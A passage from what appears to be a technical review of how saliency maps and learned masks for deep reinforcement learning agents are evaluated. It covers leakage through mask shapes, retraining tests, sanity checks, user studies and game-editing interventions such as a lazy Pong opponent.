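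Almost any generator that reads the whole frame will fail. Oosterhuis and colleagues checked L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, on a problem with ten binary inputs, small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage. All four exceeded it, so REAL-X reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two inputs, although the label has six possible values and two binary inputs have only four combinations.

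Their own method, SUWR, satisfies the condition by revealing the input in steps. It chooses each part to reveal based on what is already visible, and it can't hide a part after revealing it. It makes the first choice without seeing any of the input. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR revealed patches of nine pixels. With six patches, it classified more accurately than a method with one fixed mask for all pictures did with ten.

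For a game-playing agent, such a mask would have to include the places the generator checked without finding anything. But the rule is less strict when an object is unique. While a Pong ball is in play, a generator that always shows only the ball doesn't leak, even though its mask follows the ball. Any frame that looks the same through that mask has its ball in the same place and would get the same mask. The generator does leak if it sometimes adds the opponent's paddle and sometimes leaves it out for reasons that aren't visible through the mask.

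### Random fill values

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, attribute this leakage to fixed fill values. If hidden features always turn black, a predictor can infer information from which features are black. They study "switch" features, which affect the outcome only through the range they fall in, such as an oxygen level above or below a threshold. The generator can hide the oxygen bar whenever the level is safe, and the predictor learns that a hidden bar means safe. Ellinson and colleagues prove that this pair of networks has a lower loss than a pair that doesn't pass information through the mask. If oxygen is safe in 80% of frames, the generator can omit the bar in all of those frames without making predictions worse. The proof shows that this solution exists, but training may not find it.

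Their method replaces hidden features with random values drawn from the data, so that a replaced value looks like any other:

z = m⊙x + (1−m)⊙x̂

where x̂ is drawn afresh each time. The sparsity penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks first learn to predict and only later to economise. On artificial data with a switch that is equally often on and off, Hide&Seek marked the switch as important in 100% of cases, measured as the median over 20 runs. INVASE managed about 51% and L2X about 58%, close to the 50% that the leaking solution would give. REAL-X also reached 100%, but took 76 seconds where Hide&Seek took 5.

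Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage is impossible in an idealised version where masks contain only zeros and ones and replacements fit the visible features. But they treat the set of visible features as fixed, when the generator chooses it based on the input. Suppose the ball determines whether the agent moves up or down, and a lamp elsewhere on the screen is on or off at random. The generator always hides the ball, and shows the lamp only when "on" coincides with "up" or "off" with "down". Otherwise, a random value replaces the lamp. The lamp value the predictor receives then matches the action in 75% of frames, because it always matches in the half where the lamp is visible and matches by chance in half of the rest. Random replacement blocks the simplest code, but a generator can still pass on information by leaving a feature visible only when its value happens to match the action.

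Hide&Seek would also be hard to use on game frames, because it draws each feature independently and would produce speckle that a network could easily tell from real pixels. The method still found the switch when Ellinson and colleagues made all eleven inputs correlated, but neighbouring pixels follow much more regular patterns than those inputs did.

### Frozen policies can't read codes, but they have quirks

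All these proofs concern a predictor that is trained alongside the mask, or at least trained to handle masked inputs, so they apply in full to built-in masks. A frozen policy has had no such training, so it can't have learned that a dot in the corner means "fire".

A post-hoc generator can still learn mask shapes that the policy happens to respond to. Because it trains by backpropagating through the policy, it can learn that a bright strip left uncovered on a black frame resembles a paddle, or that a hard edge in one corner pushes the policy towards "left". It needs only one effective shape per action, not thousands of distinguishable positions. As in the film-review example, it can also show whichever real objects usually accompany the action and hide the ones that decided it this time.

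Swapping masks between frames can expose the first kind of leakage. The test applies the mask from a frame in which the policy moved up to a frame in which it moved down, chosen so that the mask uncovers only background. If the policy now moves up more often than it does on a blank frame, the mask's outline is driving the action. VisionMask's background fill should do well on this test because covered and uncovered background look the same, which hides the outline, whereas a black fill leaves every outline visible.

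To detect a misleading selection of real objects, which the swap misses, one can change an object the mask hides and check whether the mask changes, as the condition from Oosterhuis and colleagues suggests. For instance, if raising the opponent's hidden paddle makes the mask hide the ball too, the masked image depends on a paddle it doesn't show.

### Training a new policy on masked frames

Shi and colleagues also tested SSINet by training new agents that could see only the pixels kept by one method's masks. They averaged the returns over five training runs.

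| Game | SSINet masks | Patch-blurring maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The agents with SSINet's masks clearly learned best. Shi and colleagues present this as a measure of mask quality, but the argument about leakage applies fully here, because the new policy learns from the masked frames. SSINet's decoder takes the features of the original, fully trained agent as input. If the masks in Enduro, a racing game, shift slightly to the left whenever that agent would steer left, the new agent can learn to follow the mask and gain some of the old agent's skill. The other two kinds of map also come from the trained agent, but they were not optimised to reproduce its actions, so they may carry less information about them.

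The masks may also have helped by removing clutter. Blüml and colleagues' boxes around moving objects helped in this way without any information from a trained policy. A useful control would paint every kept pixel white and train one set of agents only on silhouettes from SSINet's masks and another only on silhouettes from an object detector. Both kinds show where the cars are, so if SSINet's silhouettes produced much better drivers, the difference would probably come from information in the masks about the old agent's decisions.

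Even without leakage, the scores would measure the new agents, which have different weights from the original and may use the visible pixels in ways it never did.

Hooker and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this type, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), for image classifiers in 2019. It was meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training the classifier on images with pixels removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues describe the steps in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Researchers compute a saliency map for every image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value, train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with more and more pixels removed, and rate the maps higher if accuracy falls faster.

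Retraining after removing the marked pixels measures how much information is left in the data, which can differ from what the original model used. Suppose a Pong policy relies only on the ball, and a mask correctly marks it. A new policy trained with the ball removed can learn to play from the opponent's paddle instead. Its score barely drops, so the correct mask gets a poor grade.

Leakage distorts the result further. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which the label is the side of the image that contains an object. A good map marks the object, so the removed pixels leave a hole on that side, and the new classifier reads the label from the hole. In general, if x′ is the altered image, M the mask and C the label, the information available to the new classifier is

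I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second to the extent that the shape can't be recovered from the altered image. If the fill value is conspicuous, the shape can be fully recovered, so the third term cancels nothing.

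Rong and colleagues therefore make the holes hard to see by filling each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus noise. They found that the rankings of saliency methods then depended much less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. Retraining also made little difference, so their test, ROAD, skips it, which cuts computation by up to 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this fill only suits images, so it can't be used for agents that observe lists of joint angles or positions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which studies classifiers, reports ROAD alongside ordinary insertion and deletion scores because the shape of the removed pixels can leak information.

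ROAD is also the better choice for a frozen policy, since it tests the policy itself. It works best for removing small regions. If a mask keeps only 5% of the screen, filling in the other 95% from those pixels produces a blurred image unlike any frame of the game.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) adds to images a trigger that changes the classifier's output. It then replaces the pixels marked by the attribution map with those from the clean image, which avoids artificial fills. If the map marks the trigger, this removes it and leaves an ordinary image.

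### Masks that ignore the policy

A generator can also learn what objects look like and outline them without regard to the policy. Such masks look sharp and plausible and may still preserve the action.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in image classifiers. An edge detector, which uses no information from the classifier, produced pictures very similar to some published saliency maps. The paper proposed two checks. One replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each layer. The other trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. If a map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

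Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. Some other methods gave ambiguous results. After several layers had been randomized, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the values were scrambled. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken such a map for one from the trained network.

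Huber and colleagues ran the first check on the Atari agents and perturbation methods from their insertion tests. Most of the maps changed considerably as the weights became random, but those from Greydanus and colleagues' patch blurring barely changed when only the output layer was random, even though that layer turns the network's features into a choice of action. Replacing the blur with black made little difference. Scoring each patch by its effect on the chosen action alone, instead of on all actions together, made the maps change much more. Huber and colleagues think the original scoring formula picks up any general disturbance of the output, and a patch that disturbs the features will disturb the output even when the output layer is random.

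SSINet's loss also compares the outputs for all actions at once, so its masks might share this weakness. Nobody seems to have checked.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. LIME did well on two measures but badly on a third, which compares edges. LIME divides a frame into the same regions whatever the network does, so the borders stay in place even when the regions' scores change.

Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence that a map is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a classifier with built-in explanations, found little similarity after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps can still be wrong. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two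 objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the check on them. When an image contains a single object, a correct map may look the same as an edge detector's output.

### Retraining the generator on a scrambled policy

A fair check requires randomising the policy's weights first and then training a new mask generator for it, with the same frames, penalty, fill value and number of training steps. Randomising the policy after the generator has been trained is uninformative. VisionMask's trained generator doesn't use the policy, so its masks would not change. SSINet's decoder takes its input from the policy's encoder, so randomising the encoder would corrupt that input and change the masks, even if they had little to do with the policy's decisions.

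A policy with random weights may choose nearly the same action in every frame. The generator can then pass the check by producing an empty mask, since that is enough to match the policy's behaviour. It helps to measure first how much the policy's output varies, and to rescale its last layer if it varies too little.

A policy that does something sensible but different makes a stronger comparison. As with the two-object images, one could train a second Pong network to report the height of the opponent's paddle and a third to report the height of the agent's own, so that the correct mask for each is known in advance. If the generator outlines the ball and both paddles every time, it has learned to find objects regardless of which ones the network uses.

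The opposite control is to swap the names of two actions, so that the policy moves down wherever it used to move up. This changes the output layer but not the information the policy uses, and each mask has the same SSINet loss as before the swap. Masks trained on the swapped policy should therefore match the old ones, apart from the usual variation between training runs.

The baseline for these comparisons is how much masks for the same policy vary between training runs. Researchers can measure this by training several generators for the original policy from different random seeds, cutting every mask to the same area, and computing how much the masks overlap. If masks for the scrambled policy overlap with the original's masks about as much as the original's masks overlap with each other, the generator is ignoring the policy. A moderate overlap is harder to interpret, because even a random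 network reacts more to a bright ball than to a flat background, so its mask may cover some of the same pixels.

Beylier and colleagues use an agent's own training history in a similar way, computing saliency on the same set of frames at many points during training. Because the frames are fixed, any change in the maps must come from the agent's weights rather than from edges or colours in the picture. Learned masks would need a separate generator for each point, but three or four points would be enough to check whether the masks change as the agent learns.

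## Comparing masks with human judgement

Researchers often compare masks with human judgement as well as with the policy. They measure how much a mask overlaps with hand-labelled regions, ask viewers to rate it, or compare it with where human players look. These comparisons measure a mask's plausibility, which can differ from its faithfulness.

### Overlap with labelled lane markings

Shi and colleagues labelled the right edge line and the dashed centre line in frames from the Duckietown driving simulator, and computed two shares for each mask:

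markings kept = area of markings inside the mask / area of all markings

background removed = area of background outside the mask / area of all background

In their sweep over penalty weights, they averaged both shares over ten frames and compared the averages with the returns that a single driving agent earned on masked frames. For each of four maps, the table shows R², the fraction of the variance in returns that each measure accounts for.

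| Map | Markings kept | Background removed | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Corner | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| U-turn | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Zigzag | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The product of the two shares tracked returns better than either share alone, though the share of markings kept correlated with returns more strongly than the "weak correlation" that Shi and colleagues describe. The product helps because either share is easy to maximise alone. A fully bright mask keeps all the markings but removes no background, and a black mask removes all the background but keeps no markings, so both have a product of zero.

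Those two masks, however, are very different as explanations of the policy. The bright one leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, while the black one hides its entire input. A measure that gives both the same score can't rank masks by faithfulness.

The labels are also a problem because they record what people expect a driver to use. Shi and colleagues base them on human driving experience and on the reward, which is highest near the centre of the right lane. But the reward only specifies where the car should be, and an agent might stay there by following the edge of the grass. A faithful mask for that agent would show the grass and score badly on both measures.

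Shi and colleagues conclude that an agent performs poorly if it neglects task-relevant information or attends too much to the background. But all these masks came from the same frozen agent, so only the frames changed, not how the agent responded to a given frame. The correlations show that this agent drives better when a filter passes the lane markings and hides the scenery.

They also compared agents trained with three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, which comes closer to testing their conclusion. The masks for SAC and TD3 kept nearly all the markings but also a lot of background, and these agents earned less than PPO on every map. The agents may have relied on the background, but SSINet builds each mask from the agent's own encoder, so the decoder may instead have been less able to separate road from scenery in the features of SAC and TD3. A comparison of five network architectures has the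 same weakness, since changing the encoder changes both the agent and the mask generator.

### Asking viewers whether a mask helps

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine frames from Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest, each with the agent's action and VisionMask's map. They report that over 89% of participants found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions.

The appendix describes the question differently. Participants answered yes or no according to whether the map's explanation "aligned with their understanding" and was reasonable. Someone who thinks Mario jumped because of an approaching enemy will say yes to a map that highlights the enemy, even if something else made the agent jump. Participants did not have to predict an action, spot a wrong map or say what the agent would do without the enemy.

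Zuo and colleagues don't describe a comparison group either. Maps from an object detector or a different agent might also have received 89%. They write that the maps help users "calibrate appropriate trust", but showing this would have required cases in which trust was misplaced and a count of how often participants noticed.

Greydanus and colleagues ran a more informative study with the Breakout agent that they had trained to read hint pixels. Participants watched videos of this agent and a normal one, first without saliency maps and then with them. Before seeing the maps, most said the hint-reading agent relied mainly on the ball. Afterwards, 68% named the hint pixels, and 58% judged the normal agent's strategy to be more robust. The answers moved in the direction that the training setup suggests is right, but everyone saw the maps second, so some of the change could come from watching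 the videos twice.

Ratings can also be compared with how well people answer a question that has a right answer. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of these agents' decisions and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

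| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Chart and description of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the reward charts least, yet did second best with them. They did no better than chance with saliency maps, and the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They were still confident or very confident in 47% of their answers about these maps, but only 24% of those confident answers were correct.

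This is a hard test for a saliency map, which concerns one action in one frame and was not meant to reveal a long-term goal. The study also had no control group that saw the frames without explanations. Still, it is good evidence that people's sense of understanding is a poor substitute for a measurement of how well they understand.

### Similarity to human gaze

Eye tracking measures people's behaviour rather than their opinions. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps of Atari agents with the gaze of expert players, whose games were slowed down so that they could look properly at each frame. Agents often get into situations that experts avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a network on the gaze data to predict where a person would look in any frame. On held-out data, its predictions had a correlation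 of 0.56 with real gaze.

They trained 540 agents on six games and made the agents' maps by blurring patches, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. For each game they took 100 frames from a trained PPO agent's play and correlated the agents' maps with the predicted gaze. The average correlation was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 for trained ones. Maps from agents trained with different random seeds correlated at 0.924 with one another, so random variation in training does not fully explain the gap between agents and people.

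The value for untrained networks is a useful baseline. They have learned nothing about the game, but their maps already resemble human gaze a little, because both respond to conspicuous objects. Any map that picks out objects should therefore show some agreement with people.

During training, similarity to gaze and game score rose together, with an average correlation of 0.813. Any two quantities that increase with training will be correlated, so this number is weaker evidence than it looks. But the correlation with score was lower for two controls, at 0.404 for similarity to a map of moving pixels and −0.258 for similarity to a map of conspicuous colours and edges. Across agents trained with other algorithms, similarity to gaze also went with higher scores (an average correlation of 0.631 over five games). It seems that better agents tend to respond to what experts look at.

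Guo and colleagues treat gaze as an incomplete record of what matters to a player. People remember things they have already looked at, so an object can influence a player who isn't looking at it. The researchers therefore added a second measure that penalises a map much more for missing places where people look than for marking extra ones.

In their experiments with the discount factor, Seaquest agents with a factor of 0.9 concentrated on an approaching enemy, as people did, while agents with 0.99 or more also responded to the oxygen bar. A person can glance at the bar and remember it, but an agent that sees only the last few frames has to read it every time. A faithful mask for that agent should therefore mark the bar more often than people look at it, which would make the mask less similar to human attention.

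Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to diagnose the agent's mistakes, examining 100 frames per game from just before it lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones, and the researchers interpret this as a failure to notice the relevant objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than in ordinary frames, and they interpret this as noticing the right objects but choosing the wrong action.

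This distinction depends on the maps being faithful. Huber and colleagues found that patch-blurring maps barely change when the policy's output layer is randomized. An agent whose features encode a ghost, but whose output layer gives it no weight, might still get a map that marks the ghost. Whether that counts as attending to the ghost is partly a matter of definition, but the agent's action doesn't depend on the ghost. Guo and colleagues recommend using differences from human gaze to form hypotheses, then testing them by manipulating the game.

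### Choosing the mask that looks right

A mask's agreement with people is even weaker evidence if researchers used that agreement to choose the mask. They usually have several methods, penalty weights and fill values to try, and it is natural to keep the setting that gives the cleanest picture. According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers studying agents typically show maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers seldom support the resulting claims with further experiments.

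Suppose a team trains twenty masks for the same policy and keeps the one that looks best. If plausibility and faithfulness both follow a normal distribution across the masks, with a correlation of ρ, the expected gains from this choice, in standard deviations, are

gain in plausibility ≈ 1.87

gain in faithfulness ≈ 1.87ρ

If ρ is 0, the chosen mask looks far better than average but is no more faithful. If ρ is 0.2, faithfulness improves by about 0.37 standard deviations. If the agent relies on something odd, such as the lake beside the road, ρ may well be negative, and choosing by eye then favours masks that hide the problem. A later user study will not reveal this, because the participants share the researchers' expectations about driving.

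There is a reasonable defence of judging masks by eye. Many games can be played well in only a limited number of ways, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that good agents tend to respond to the same objects as experts. A strong agent's mask is therefore more likely to be right if it falls on the ball than if it falls on an empty corner, and ρ is probably positive for most agents. But people often want an explanation because they suspect that their agent is an exception, and in that case knowing what is true of most agents doesn't help them.

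Readability also matters, because an explanation that nobody can use has no value. RISE's grey maps for Mario, for example, did well on the deletion test but would be no use to someone debugging the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should test explanations with people, because explanations are meant for people. It makes sense to discard masks that fail the tests of faithfulness first, and then choose the most readable of the rest.

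Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings only record people's opinions. They propose asking people to predict the agent's next action, or to identify a change to the situation that would make the agent act differently.

### Can people predict what the agent will do?

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested how well 40 people could predict the moves of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Participants watched clips that ended just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw three saliency maps, which shaded each object by how much erasing it changed the agent's estimate of the return. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%.

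With 20 people in each group, this result is compatible with the maps helping by about 9 percentage points or hurting by about 6. The effect also varied widely between clips. In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man could go left towards a cherry or down towards some dots. In the screenshot group, 75% expected her to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted she would go down. The maps helped significantly in two of the ten clips, and the screenshots in one.

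The maps could also have revealed the answer, because Iyer and colleagues computed them for the agent's preferred action. VisionMask would have the same problem, since its mask for the chosen action may reveal that action. It is safer to have people study masks on some frames and then predict actions in other frames without masks.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, came close to this design. They had 124 people with no background in AI predict which of four objects an agent would attack in a simple strategy game. After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did, together with saliency maps, bars showing its expected rewards, both, or neither. Each participant did this 14 times, so they could use earlier explanations to make later predictions.

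No group improved over time. In four of the 14 situations, at least 75% of the participants who saw no explanation were right. In three others, participants who saw both kinds of explanation did worst and those who saw none did best, apparently because the first group tried to take too much into account. When participants described the agent's strategy at the end, those who had seen both kinds scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. The effect of saliency maps across all groups was weaker (p = 0.086).

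In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a similar split for image classifiers. The maps helped people learn about some features the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) also asked people what a StarCraft II agent would do next, with and without explanations, but the explanations came from causal models instead of maps.

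None of these studies of agents tested learned masks, and in none of them did people predict what the agent would do in situations that the researchers had deliberately changed. Changed situations matter because people with right and wrong beliefs about an agent often make the same predictions about ordinary play. In Pong, the opponent's paddle usually stays level with the ball, so someone who thinks the agent follows the ball will make the same predictions as someone who thinks it follows the paddle. If the researchers move the paddle to the top of the screen and the ball to the bottom, the two people will make different predictions, and the agent's action will show which of them is right.

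A good study would train several agents that play equally well but rely on different cues. Participants would be randomly assigned to watch recorded play with the learned masks, with an object detector's outlines, or with neither. Everyone would then predict the agents' actions in the same changed situations, with no masks shown. The mask group would have to predict better than both other groups, since outlines might help simply by drawing attention to the objects. Detecting an improvement from 55% to 65% correct would take about 370 predictions per group, and more in practice, because answers from the same person are not independent.

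## Changing the game to test what the agent relies on

If a Pong agent follows the ball, it should keep following it after someone edits the game so that the opponent's paddle no longer tracks the ball. This edit separates two cues that normally move together, whereas hiding pixels only removes cues. Atrey and colleagues turned this kind of edit into a procedure for testing what people conclude from saliency maps.

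### Writing a claim that can fail

The procedure starts with a template:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

If a Pong mask highlights the ball and the agent's paddle, researchers might infer that the agent has learned to track the ball's height and so moves its paddle to meet the ball. To test this hypothesis, they change the game state and compare the agent's behaviour and the saliency with what the hypothesis predicts. If it is right, moving the ball should change where the agent's paddle goes, and the salient spot should move with the ball. Moving the opponent's paddle should affect neither the agent's paddle nor the salient spot.

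Some published claims are too vague to test by changing the game. For example, Atrey and colleagues quote a claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

A survey of 90 papers found 46 claims based on saliency maps. All 46 were that the agent focuses on a salient area, and 40 also used this to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three had further evidence. For one, this was more saliency maps from further runs, and for the other two, researchers changed what was on the screen. In one of these two tests, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet.

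Nine of the 46 claims concern attention maps, and none came with an experiment. In one, Mott and colleagues suggest that their Space Invaders agent places "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one. Moving bullets across the supposed wires, and just past them, would have tested this.

### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they alter.

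| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | teleporting the agent |

Most saliency methods use distortions, such as blurring a patch. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that is meant to change one thing but accidentally changes other relevant things too.

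The same edit can fall into different rows depending on the claim. Freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong doesn't change the ball, so it preserves the concept in the claim that the agent tracks the ball. But it changes the concept in the claim that the agent aims its shots past the opponent.

The scheme has no separate row for deliberately changing a concept, such as the ball's height, although this is often the most useful test.

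### Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They trained agents with A2C and tested three kinds of map: gradient maps, patch-blurring maps, and object maps, which measure the effect of erasing whole objects. They did not test attention maps or learned masks.

People often say that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues then shifted the whole brick pattern, including the tunnel, sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern.

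The map's brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not only on its presence. This is good evidence against reading the map as "the agent recognises tunnels". It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at them, because the experiment compared saliency maps, not shots. An agent could have learned to aim only at tunnels on the right. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel, from matched starting positions on both sides, would test that.

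Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its route. They either reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000.

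Every change affected how much reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early. Resets and random numbers did the most harm. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual course. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the four edits. Even the highest value means that one accounts for less than 8% of the variance in the other. (Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were insignificant, while the p-values they list make all but one significant. It hardly matters, because successive time steps aren't independent and the correlations are small either way.)

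The map correctly marked the score as salient, since changing the score changed how the agent played. But the map didn't show which changes would be harmful. The drop in reward also doesn't prove that the score guided the agent's route. A score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play, and the unfamiliar digits might have disturbed the network in some other way.

In the last case study, Amidar's enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which would fit an agent that has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. With object maps, the pattern was inconsistent even in ordinary play. With patch-blurring maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary frames when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13,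 with no consistent sign. In ordinary play, distance had apparently varied with something else that affected saliency, such as the part of the board where enemies and player tend to meet. This experiment also measured only saliency, so the agent may still have been good at avoiding enemies.

These experiments did not test learned masks, so extending the results to them is an inference. Mask generators such as SSINet and VisionMask train on frames from ordinary play, and they too output only a region of the picture, so someone still has to guess which property of that region matters and how the agent uses it. Learned masks might follow changes in the game better or worse than the maps in these experiments.

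### Pong with an unhelpful opponent

Pong's built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle. Estimating the ball's height from the paddle with a straight-line formula would therefore leave a typical error of

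√(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 0.09

standard deviations. The agent's paddle can travel 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is 45 pixels and the typical error is about 4. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that never looked at the ball's height could still line up with it most of the time.

In Pong, saliency maps for trained PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would watch. The PPO agents averaged 16.4 in the ordinary game, on a scale from −21 to 21. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the scores of both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, which is −20.7.

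The explanation came from a different type of agent, called SCoBots, which receives a list of objects and their positions. Its policy can be converted into a decision tree that people can read. In the tree that Delfosse and colleagues show, the action depends on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They suspect that the opponent's paddle is a more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen. The agent did not need this shortcut. When they removed the opponent from its inputs and retrained it, it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

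A missing paddle also makes the screen look unlike anything in training, which could disrupt even an agent that doesn't rely on the paddle. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test with a collection of modified Atari games. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. All the objects remain visible in places where they often appear, and only the combination of positions is unusual.

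PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong dropped from 16.0 to −12.6 when they played the lazy version. Agents trained on the lazy version scored 18.1 on it, so the screen contains enough information to play it well. Human players did poorly at both, but the change didn't make them worse. They scored −13.7 in the ordinary game and −12.2 in the lazy one.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with agents from six training methods. The scores are averages over the middle half of the episodes.

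| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA is the exception because it hardly seems to need a moving opponent, though it was not the strongest agent in ordinary Pong. A faithful mask generator should therefore give the opponent's paddle less weight for IMPALA than for DQN, which makes IMPALA useful for checking masks.

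Blüml and colleagues argue for making games easier, since an agent might fail at a harder version simply through lack of skill. When they tested people on modified versions of 15 games, scores rose in 13, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. However, a game that is easier for people can still be unfamiliar to a network. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the C51 agent's score fell from 32 to 0 when they stopped all the cars. The agent depends on something that changed, but we can't tell what from the score alone.

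The evidence for Pong is more specific because it includes a readable decision tree and a retrained agent that confirms what the tree suggests. The direction of the agent's mistakes would be further evidence. An agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle should move its own paddle toward the height where the opponent stopped. Recording the heights of both paddles throughout the game would be a stronger test than comparing final scores.

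### What a sparse mask could show

Four hypothetical Pong policies all need to see the agent's own paddle but differ in what they aim for. In an ordinary frame, the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 120. Editing the frame moves the opponent's paddle to 40 and leaves the ball at 120.

| What the policy follows | Ordinary frame | Edited frame | Smallest sufficient region, besides its own paddle |
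|---|---|---|---|
| The ball only | 120 | 120 | ball |
| The opponent's paddle only | 120 | 40 | opponent's paddle |
| The ball, or the paddle if it sees no ball | 120 | 120 | ball |
| The paddle, or the ball if it sees no paddle | 120 | 40 | ball |

The policy in the last row follows the opponent whenever both objects are visible, yet its smallest sufficient mask shows the ball. As in the earlier example with two inputs, the penalty is lower for showing the ball because the ball covers fewer pixels. This mask would preserve the agent's action in every ordinary frame, and someone looking at the mask would expect the agent to cope with a lazy opponent.

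All four policies behave the same way in ordinary play, so recording their behaviour on ordinary frames can't distinguish them. Collecting more frames helps very little, because the two cues, the ball and the paddle, almost never conflict. Hiding pixels distinguishes some of the policies. If the ball is hidden, the policy that follows only the ball can no longer aim correctly, while the one that follows only the paddle still can. But hiding pixels can't distinguish the policies in the last two rows, since both aim correctly whenever either object is visible. They differ only when both objects are visible in different places, and producing enough of these frames requires changing the game.

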